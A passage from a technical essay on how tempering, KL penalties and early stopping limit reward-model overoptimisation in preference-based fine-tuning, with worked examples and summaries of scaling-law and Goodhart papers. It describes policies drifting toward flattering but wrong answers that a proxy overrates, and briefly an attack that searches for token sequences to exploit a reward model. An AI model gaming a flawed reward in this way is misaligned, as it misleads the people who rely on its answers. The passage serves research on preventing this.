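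The result is close to a restatement of definitions, and it leaves open why the posterior underfits. It is still useful because it shows that a wrong model doesn't always call for discounting the data. Zhang demonstrates this with linear regressions simple enough to compute the posterior exactly. One wrong likelihood makes the posterior underfit, so an η above 1 helps, while another makes it overfit, so an η below 1 helps. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression is an example of overfitting, while Bayesian neural networks often behave like the underfitting case. Because Zhang's posteriors are exact, they also show that a cold posterior effect can occur without a poor approximation, though poor approximations often strengthen it.

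Zhang's chapter also gives a way to read what a given η assumes. A tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, with an altered likelihood and an altered prior. For a choice between two responses, the new likelihood turns a probability p into

p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)

In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the same as multiplying every score gap by η. A 70% chance of preferring A becomes 60% with an η of 0.5, and 84% with an η of 2. The new prior shifts in the same direction, and with an η below 1 it favours models that predict nearly even splits. Discounting preference labels therefore means assuming that annotators choose more randomly than the reward model's scores imply. A developer can check this assumption where repeated labels exist.

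### Large samples

With enough data, η may barely change the prediction for the next annotator. If 700 out of 1,000 annotators choose A and the prior is again worth ten labels, ordinary Bayes estimates the share at 69.8%, and an η of 0.5 gives 69.6%. The posterior is wider when η is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.4.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. As the sample grows, the predictions for every η in a fixed range converge on those of the best-fitting parameter value. This holds even if the model is wrong, provided that the posterior concentrates around one value. In simulations with normal data, they varied η from 0.01 to 100, and accuracy barely changed over most of that range, even in moderate samples. The theorem also covers an η that shrinks as data arrive, if nη still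 grows without limit. It doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, because they cap nη.

Discounting can't remove a systematic error such as labelers' shared preference for long answers. With any fixed η, the predictions have the same bias once the posterior has concentrated, and a smaller η only increases the number of labels this takes.

The theorem is less decisive for noise. McLatchie and colleagues found that η could still affect predictions from 100 coin tosses, and they warn against treating maximum fit as a safe default. If the first few tosses all come up tails, maximum fit predicts tails forever. They also state that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions. A reward model is a neural network with far more parameters than training comparisons, so tens of thousands of labels are not a large sample for it. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression failed in such conditions, with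 100 points, up to 50 coefficients and a posterior that had not yet concentrated.

### Choosing η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing η. One, by Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, sets η so that the update is expected to yield as much information as it would if the model were right. Another, by Simon Lyddon and colleagues, matches the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. A third, by Nicholas Syring and Martin, resamples the data many times and adjusts η until 95% intervals contain the target about 95% of the time.

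All four methods for choosing η did well when the model was only mildly wrong. In a regression whose noise depended heavily on one predictor, only Syring and Martin's method kept the coverage of its intervals near 95%. The four methods gave about equally accurate estimates, which fits the view that η mainly controls how certain the posterior is.

Another of Wu and Martin's tests shows that if a likelihood leads to the wrong quantity, the likelihood itself has to be changed, because changing η won't correct it. They estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients report feeling better, using a logistic model of the wrong shape. When the shape was badly wrong, none of the four methods for choosing η corrected the intervals. They then replaced the likelihood with a loss that defined the threshold directly, and Syring and Martin's method reached 95% coverage.

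The usual way to choose η for prediction is to try several values on held-out data. Lee and colleagues turn this into a Bayesian estimate of η. They split the data into a training part and a calibration part, compute the tempered posterior from the training part for many values of η, and measure how well each predicts the calibration part. Combining these results with a prior over η gives a range of plausible values as well as a best one. This is consistent with McLatchie and colleagues' finding that η becomes irrelevant as the training sample grows, because Lee and colleagues hold the training sample fixed and let the calibration sample grow, so information about η keeps accumulating.

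In neural networks, trying each value of η or T can require another compute-intensive run. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) avoids this search by choosing the temperature that maximises a likelihood function. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning T on validation data before putting effort into choosing between simple priors.

The score used for tuning matters as much as the procedure. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, cross-validation picked a good η when scored by squared error and a terrible one when scored by log loss. Cross-validation is also risky with small samples. When McLatchie and colleagues applied it to small, normally distributed samples, it mostly picked values that either ignored the data or fit them as closely as possible. SafeBayes only searches values up to 1, so it can't give the data more weight even when they deserve it.

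### Noisy labels or a poor prior

In the simplest case, one formula covers both discounting and overweighting. Suppose a model assumes that the noise has variance v and that true values vary around the prior mean with variance A, while the real variances are v* and A*. The tempered posterior mean equals the correct one when

η = (v / v*) × (A* / A)

The evidence should be discounted when the labels are noisier than the model assumes, which makes v/v* less than 1, or when the prior is too loose, which makes A*/A less than 1. A loose prior explains why SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes in one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments even though the likelihood was correct. The prior in that experiment allowed for coefficients with about a thousand times their real variance.

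A prior that is too strong has the opposite effect. If true values lie further from the prior mean than the prior allows, A*/A is above 1, and discounting the labels pulls the estimate further towards the prior mean, which is a poor guess. The two errors can occur together. If the labels have twice the assumed variance and the true values have four times the assumed variance, the right η is 2, so a developer who halves the labels' weight because they are noisy moves it in the wrong direction.

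According to the literature, then, the evidence should be discounted when the likelihood overstates it, but not when the prior is already too strong. For preference data, hurried annotators and many comparisons drawn from one ranking are reasons to set η below 1. Labels filtered for agreement and a starting point far from what people want are reasons to set η higher.

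## How does staying close to a reference model discount preference evidence?

Developers rarely compute a tempered posterior for a language model. They usually choose a KL coefficient, β, instead. The two are closely related because the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has the form of a tempered Bayesian update.

### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the trained policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the score. Training tries to maximise the sum, over all responses, of

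π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the sum gives

objective = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the one best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity, which also shows that any other policy falls short of π* by β times its divergence from π*. In statistical physics, π* is a Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning papers by Kappen, Todorov and Ziebart from 2005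 to 2010, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The Bayesian interpretation comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). If we treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r) as the likelihood, then π* is the tempered posterior with η = 1/β. Setting β to 2 halves the weight of the scores, and setting it to 0.5 doubles it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes the same formula as a generalised Bayes update and calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

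Fan adds that practical training algorithms only approximate π*. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish choosing the target distribution from getting the model to match it. Raising β changes the target, whereas stopping training early leaves the model short of an unchanged target, so the two kinds of underfitting may produce different policies.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is vague, B is good, and C is flattering and wrong. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Annotators overrate flattery, so the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, while the gold rewards, which represent what people actually want, are 0, 1 and 0.

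| β | Chance of A, B and C | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 4 | 52%, 33%, 14% | 0.62 | 0.335 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 28%, 38%, 34% | 1.06 | 0.379 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.2%, 5%, 95% | 1.94 | 0.052 | 2.02 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward rises and then drops sharply. A response gains probability only while its score is above the policy's current average. The reference policy's average is 0.5, so B, with a score of 1, gains at first, mostly at the expense of A. B starts to lose probability once C has raised the average to 1, at a β of about 1.12, where the gold reward peaks at 0.380. Below a β of about 0.56, the policy is worse than before training.

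Even the best β compensates poorly for the proxy's error. A policy that always gave B would have a gold reward of 1, and no β gets near that because the proxy scores C above B. If the proxy had been right, staying close to the reference model would only have done harm, reducing B's share from 96% at a β of 0.25 to 54% at a β of 1.

### β as a shrinkage factor

The proxy in that example is wrong in a systematic way. With random errors, the connection to shrinkage is exact. Suppose each proxy score is the true reward plus normally distributed noise of variance v, and the true rewards vary around 0 with variance A. The posterior mean of a response's true reward is then k times its proxy score, where k = A/(A + v). Putting the posterior means into the formula for π* gives

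exp(k × r(y)/β) = exp(r(y)/(β/k))

Multiplying every score by the shrinkage factor k has the same effect as dividing β by k. If the noise is as large as the real variation, k is 0.5 and β should double.

Seven of the ten annotators chose A, so fitting their choices as closely as possible gives a score gap of 0.85. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time. Shrinking the gap to 0.40 would lower that to 60%, and so would raising β to about 2.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize the KL penalty in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, but they allow that β can be useful in this way, as a "calibration parameter" for a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons.

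But if β is zero, dividing it by k still gives zero. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change the order of the scores, so the noise justifies raising β only if the developer already wants a positive β for some other reason.

Korbak and colleagues offer such a reason. Without the KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that nobody would want a model that produces only one text, even if the scores were perfect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, which the KL term "merely opposes". It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards and no longer needs the KL term to prevent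 collapse.

This only partly answers the objection that nothing can beat maximising correct scores, because it assumes that variety has some value the scores leave out. For some tasks, it may not. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

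### Where the Bayesian reading fails

Unlike a likelihood, exp(r/β) is not the probability of anything a person observed, but it is proportional to the probability that a response passes an invented filter. We draw a response from the reference policy, keep it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score, and otherwise draw again. The responses we keep follow π* exactly. In the three-response example with a β of 1, the filter keeps A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The "evidence" in the update is that a response passed this filter, and the developer decides how strict the filter is by choosing β.

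This procedure doesn't use the number of labels, so a score of 2 counts the same whether it comes from one comparison or ten thousand. A real posterior would differ between these two cases, because its prior would be about what people want and each label would shift it a little. The prior in π* is about which response to give. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading gives "limited guidance" for design choices such as hyperparameters, which include β.

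For the same reason, β cannot correct a ranking. In the earlier example, the familiar response had an estimated score of 1.0, and the unfamiliar one, which was really worse, had a much noisier estimate of 1.5. If the reference policy gives both equally often, the trained policy prefers the worse one at every β, and a larger β only brings the odds closer to even. If the reference policy gives the familiar response nine times as often, the trained policy prefers the familiar one for any β above about 0.23. The correction in this case comes entirely from the reference probabilities, so it works only if the responses with low reference probabilities are the ones with unreliable scores.

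For text, a low reference probability may be poor evidence that a response's score is unreliable. Xiao and colleagues point out that a response's probability is a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), so it tends to shrink exponentially as the response gets longer. A long answer can be millions of times less probable than a short one without being any stranger or less well covered by the labels. β still does not penalise length as such, because π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its score.

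### A pull that does not fade

A fixed β keeps pulling the policy toward the reference no matter how many labels accumulate, whereas the effect of η fades with more labels under the conditions that McLatchie and colleagues studied. In the three-response example, with correct scores and a β of 1, the policy gave B only 54% of the time, and more data would not raise that share. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes the optimal policy as one that "deliberately retains probability on lower-reward responses" to stay near the reference.

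Kang measures progress in two ways as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The first is how close the trained policy is to π* for the true reward, and the known guarantee is that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second is how much reward is lost by taking the response with the highest learned score, and Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially in n. The proof assumes that the class of reward models contains the true one and that the best response always leads by some minimum margin. Annotators' near-ties would often violate the second assumption. Where both hold, the data can be enough to identify the best response while the policy, by design, still gives the others. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly warns that an algorithm can do well on the regularised objective without doing as well as possible on plain reward.

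Staying close to the reference policy affects rare responses most. If every score lies between −1 and 1 and β is 1, training can multiply a response's probability by at most e², or about 7.4. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million times can therefore reach at most about seven in a million, however many people prefer it. A response that the reference policy never gives will still have a probability of zero after training.

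Shrinkage would fade. If each score is an average over n labels, the noise variance is v/n and the corrected setting is

β × (1 + v/(nA))

Here β is the value the developer would choose if the scores were exact. When v equals A, the correction doubles β for a single label, but adds only 10% for ten labels and 0.1% for a thousand. A developer who keeps an old β after collecting a hundred times more data per prompt is therefore correcting for noise that is mostly gone. In practice, new labels usually go to new prompts, and the noise in a neural reward model's score depends on more than the number of labels, so developers can't calculate the right β from this formula.

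The pull weakens if developers replace the reference policy between training rounds. If a second round uses the first round's result as its reference, with the same β and the same scores, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the outcome is the original reference policy times exp(2r/β). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives that repeated rounds are equivalent to a single optimisation against the original reference at a different nominal β. Here, m rounds at β equal one round at β/m. Four cautious-looking rounds at a β of 1 would take the three-response example to the bottom row of its table, where the gold reward is 0.052.

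The outcome is less predictable when each new policy also supplies the responses that people compare. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Its optimum has the same exponential form but uses a response's average win rate in place of its score. If updates are aggressive and most comparisons come from the current policy, the policy can oscillate forever when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), or collapse towards a single response when preferences have a consistent order. Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges for suitable settings, and they found similar behaviour in DPO.

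### Preference collapse

So far the reference policy has served as a safe place to stay near. Xiao and colleagues argue that it is itself a source of error, even when the reward model is perfect. Their standard is preference matching. On questions where people legitimately differ, they want the policy to give each response in the proportion that the reward model implies, which under an extension of Bradley–Terry to many options is

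π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all responses)

If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a policy that matches their preferences recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. With a β of 1, the KL-regularised optimum instead multiplies the reward model's odds by the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy already favours coffee 90 to 10, the trained policy recommends coffee 95% of the time. If the reference policy favours tea 90 to 10, the trained policy recommends coffee only 21% of the time, even though most people prefer it. When the reference policy gives an option almost no probability, the trained policy almost never recommends it, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

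Lowering β reduces the influence of the reference but exaggerates the majority preference. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, a β of 1 reproduces the 70% preference for coffee exactly, while a β of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%. But real models rarely give two texts equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy very often put nearly all of the pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's splits were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of the reference policy's imbalance.

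If length is the cause, though, the lopsided splits are weak evidence about opinions. A model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, and the probability of one wording relative to another doesn't measure how often the model recommends tea. Matching is also defined over wordings rather than opinions. If all responses score equally, but there are a thousand ways to recommend coffee and only ten to recommend tea, a matching policy recommends coffee 99% of the time. The bias that Xiao and colleagues derive is real for a question with a few fixed answers, but measuring it in free text would require grouping the responses by meaning first.

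### Matching preferences without the reference policy

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The new objective is

expected reward + average of −log π(y)

Xiao and colleagues prove that, among penalties that depend only on the policy's own probability for a response, only the entropy term produces exact matching, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Its coefficient is fixed at 1. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a β of 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible response the same probability.

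Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, however, and nothing keeps a policy trained this way from producing it. One sample output just repeats the word "thank". Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B under plain preference matching and about 7 under the usual KL penalty. The reward model provided little information about strings that no annotator saw, so the knowledge of what counts as a sensible answer had to come from the reference policy, which is a strong point in favour of the KL penalty. But the reference policy also brings unwanted leanings, and the same β scales the influence of both the knowledge and the leanings.

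The practical version tries to separate them with a threshold. Only the entropy term applies when the reference probability is above the threshold, and the KL penalty applies when it is below. In theory, the policy then matches preferences among the responses that are plausible under the reference policy. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which presumably apply to single tokens, since hardly any whole response has a probability that high. The theorem concerns whole responses, so it doesn't directly cover thresholds on single tokens.

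To test the method, Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split on pairs of responses, where zero means a perfect match. With the best threshold in each case, the method did better than the standard penalty at all three values of β they tried:

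| Model and β | Standard KL penalty | Preference matching, best threshold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The remaining mismatch is large, and the improvement had side effects. For Llama-2-7B at a β of 1, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd because the method is designed to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on outputs to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

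Human judges did not rate the answers either. The measure treats the reward model as the truth, so a policy that reproduced all the noise in the labels would get a perfect result. Preference matching removes a discount that can suppress minority preferences but also limits the influence of noisy scores. The experiments could not show which of these two effects the policy had lost.

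## How far can a policy follow learned preferences before it gets worse?

To find the point where further training starts to hurt, researchers need a measure of what people want that is separate from the score they are optimising. Asking people at every step would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold reward.

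### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results well:

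best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. A larger b means an earlier and lower peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the policy has lost its whole gain when its KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, this happens at e², or about 7.4, times the value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

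Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also raised the gold reward and delayed its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on a small dataset four times left the gold reward unchanged, but using four times as much data raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues ran most of the reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same, and the policy stopped moving sooner. A stronger penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though in theory the two can lead to different policies. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

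Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the labels cover, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length far outside that range. Independent, normally distributed noise of equal size for every response can't cause the fall, because it only scales the expected gain down by the shrinkage factor k and never turns it into a loss.

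### The same shape without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods also follow this pattern, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

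Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model started to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, both fitted the win rates well, so the fits are not evidence for one formula over the other.

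Among models of the same size, how well a model fitted the preference data was almost unrelated to how good its summaries were, as measured by win rate. This was true whether fit was measured by training loss or by accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose the data contain two opposite labels for the same pair of responses. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. A policy that produces each response half the time can meet this condition, and so can one that almost always produces a third response that no annotator has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible text, so many policies fit them equally well, and some of those put most of their probability on responses nobody has compared.

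However, a tight KL budget does not remove every flaw. The models that stayed closest to the reference model relied more on response length, a simple feature, than those that moved further. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on the features that are easiest to learn.

### A budget that grows with the logarithm of the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap, and hence how far comparisons made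 for one prompt help with another. The reference policy chooses among the candidates without any knowledge of their rewards. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two limits. Under the reference policy, the gold reward of the chosen response is a draw from the normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Raising its average by Δ requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, however much the developer knows, so a policy with a divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K).

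The other limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for a new prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the candidates it has information about, and the highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Substituting 2pM for m, plus 1 for the option of choosing an unknown response, gives the second half of the bound.

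The bound is nearly tight. If the developer compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, the labels rank all of them. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, this approach comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when both the budget and the data are large. The same holds if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

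The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one lets the policy change in ways that the labels give no information about.

A hundredfold increase in data therefore adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the budget, whatever the starting point. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain is at most 3.7σ. A hundred times the data raises this limit by 29%, to 4.8σ, and another hundredfold increase raises it by only 18%, to 5.7σ. If the rewards are normal and the scores are exact, a policy trained with coefficient β moves σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference. The first hundredfold increase then justifies lowering β by slightly less than a quarter. The earlier correction to β for noise shrinks faster than this as data grows because it assumes that extra labels go to the same responses.

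The theorem limits the gain but does not prove that the gold reward falls once the policy exceeds the budget. In the matching construction, the proxy scores are correct posterior means, so optimizing them further never does harm but adds no benefit. The gold reward falls only if the proxy has worse errors, as real reward models do.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number of comparisons by adding prompts.

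They tested each proxy on 128 prompts it had not seen, with 8,192 responses per prompt. Two methods applied the proxy to these responses. One was best-of-n, and the other reweighted the responses by the exponential formula for the best KL-regularised policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation. They then compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M, each with two free constants. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for:

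| Proxy size, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, no noise, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all settings, the R² for √(log M) was between 0.970 and 0.992 without label noise and between 0.947 and 0.963 with it. The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, more than the about 18% of dissenting labels that typical agreement between human annotators would imply.

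The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, since the two are hard to tell apart over this range. √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise, but log M fits very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The gold rewards were not exactly normal for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the pattern does not seem to depend closely on normality.

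The experiment has several gaps for a developer who wants to set a KL budget. The preferences came from a model, so the labels lacked the biases that human raters share. Nobody trained a policy. Both methods chose among responses that the reference policy had already generated, and the same model generated the responses in the training comparisons. Reinforcement learning can produce text unlike any of these. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward itself to find the best stopping point for each proxy, which a developer could not do. The fits describe the height of the peak, while the budget rule concerns its location. A developer could use the rule to guess how a budget that worked for one dataset should change for a larger one, but would still need fresh human judgements to find the first budget.

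### Why the true reward turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest.

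Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too, at least until the policy reaches a side. It must then move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

In the earlier example, response A is vague, B is good, and C is flattering but wrong. If B's proxy reward is raised from 1 to 1.5, the directions of the true and proxy rewards are 74° apart. Moving the policy straight in the proxy's direction shifts probability from A to both B and C, until A reaches zero and B reaches 47%. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if probability moves from B to C, which lowers the true reward from 0.47 towards 0.

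This account gives a rule for when to stop training. The developer chooses an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. Beyond that point, further training would lower at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, which might be the true reward.

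In the example, the rate after A reaches zero is 24% of the original. A developer who correctly allows for a 74° angle between the proxy and the truth has a threshold of 96%, so they stop when A reaches zero. A developer who believes the proxy is within 10° of the truth has a threshold of 17%, so they continue and end up with a policy that always gives C. The rule sets a stopping point based on how wrong the proxy is, but developers need another way to find that out.

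Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, reward functions and settings. The true reward fell after an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it stops early enough to protect against the worst reward function within the angle, even though reward would have kept rising under most of the others. The reward functions were random, so these proportions are not estimates for language models, but stopping early can lose a lot of reward even when the proxy is wrong.

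### When a small KL divergence offers no protection

So far, we have used KL divergence to measure how much damage a flawed proxy can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this measure can fail completely, depending on how common extreme scores are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

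The proof raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves everything else in proportion. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL cost is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how rare such scores were to begin with, and for a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than t. The table shows the cost of raising the average proxy reward by at least 10 in this way, first when the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and then when it is e^(−t), which is not:

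| Scores boosted | New chance of such a score | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case of the second row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. If the extreme scores are errors, people gain nothing from this policy, even though its average proxy reward is very high. A larger β would not rule it out, because β multiplies a KL divergence that is close to zero. Training would still have to find the rare high-scoring responses, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

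They also prove that lowering β can instead raise the true value without limit, so holding the policy back only reduces it. This happens when the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens each. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama responses were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. A policy that output the search's best string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy and would raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03.

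Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which would not have happened if the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, the reward model scores every response exactly except mediocre ones, whose scores are noisy. The noise has light tails and averages zero, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from mediocre responses. This is the problem of unequal reliability from the discussion of the optimizer's curse.

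Optimisation can also create heavy tails where ordinary sampling shows none. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an attack that searches for token sequences to exploit a reward model. With a KL penalty, the attack produced heavier-tailed rewards, and the gold reward rose and then fell. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a single enormous ratio dominates it. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 18 nats. Capping the proxy reward also removes the heavy tail, but it would distort tasks where the real stakes are heavy-tailed, such as trading stocks.

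### A capable agent with a slightly wrong objective

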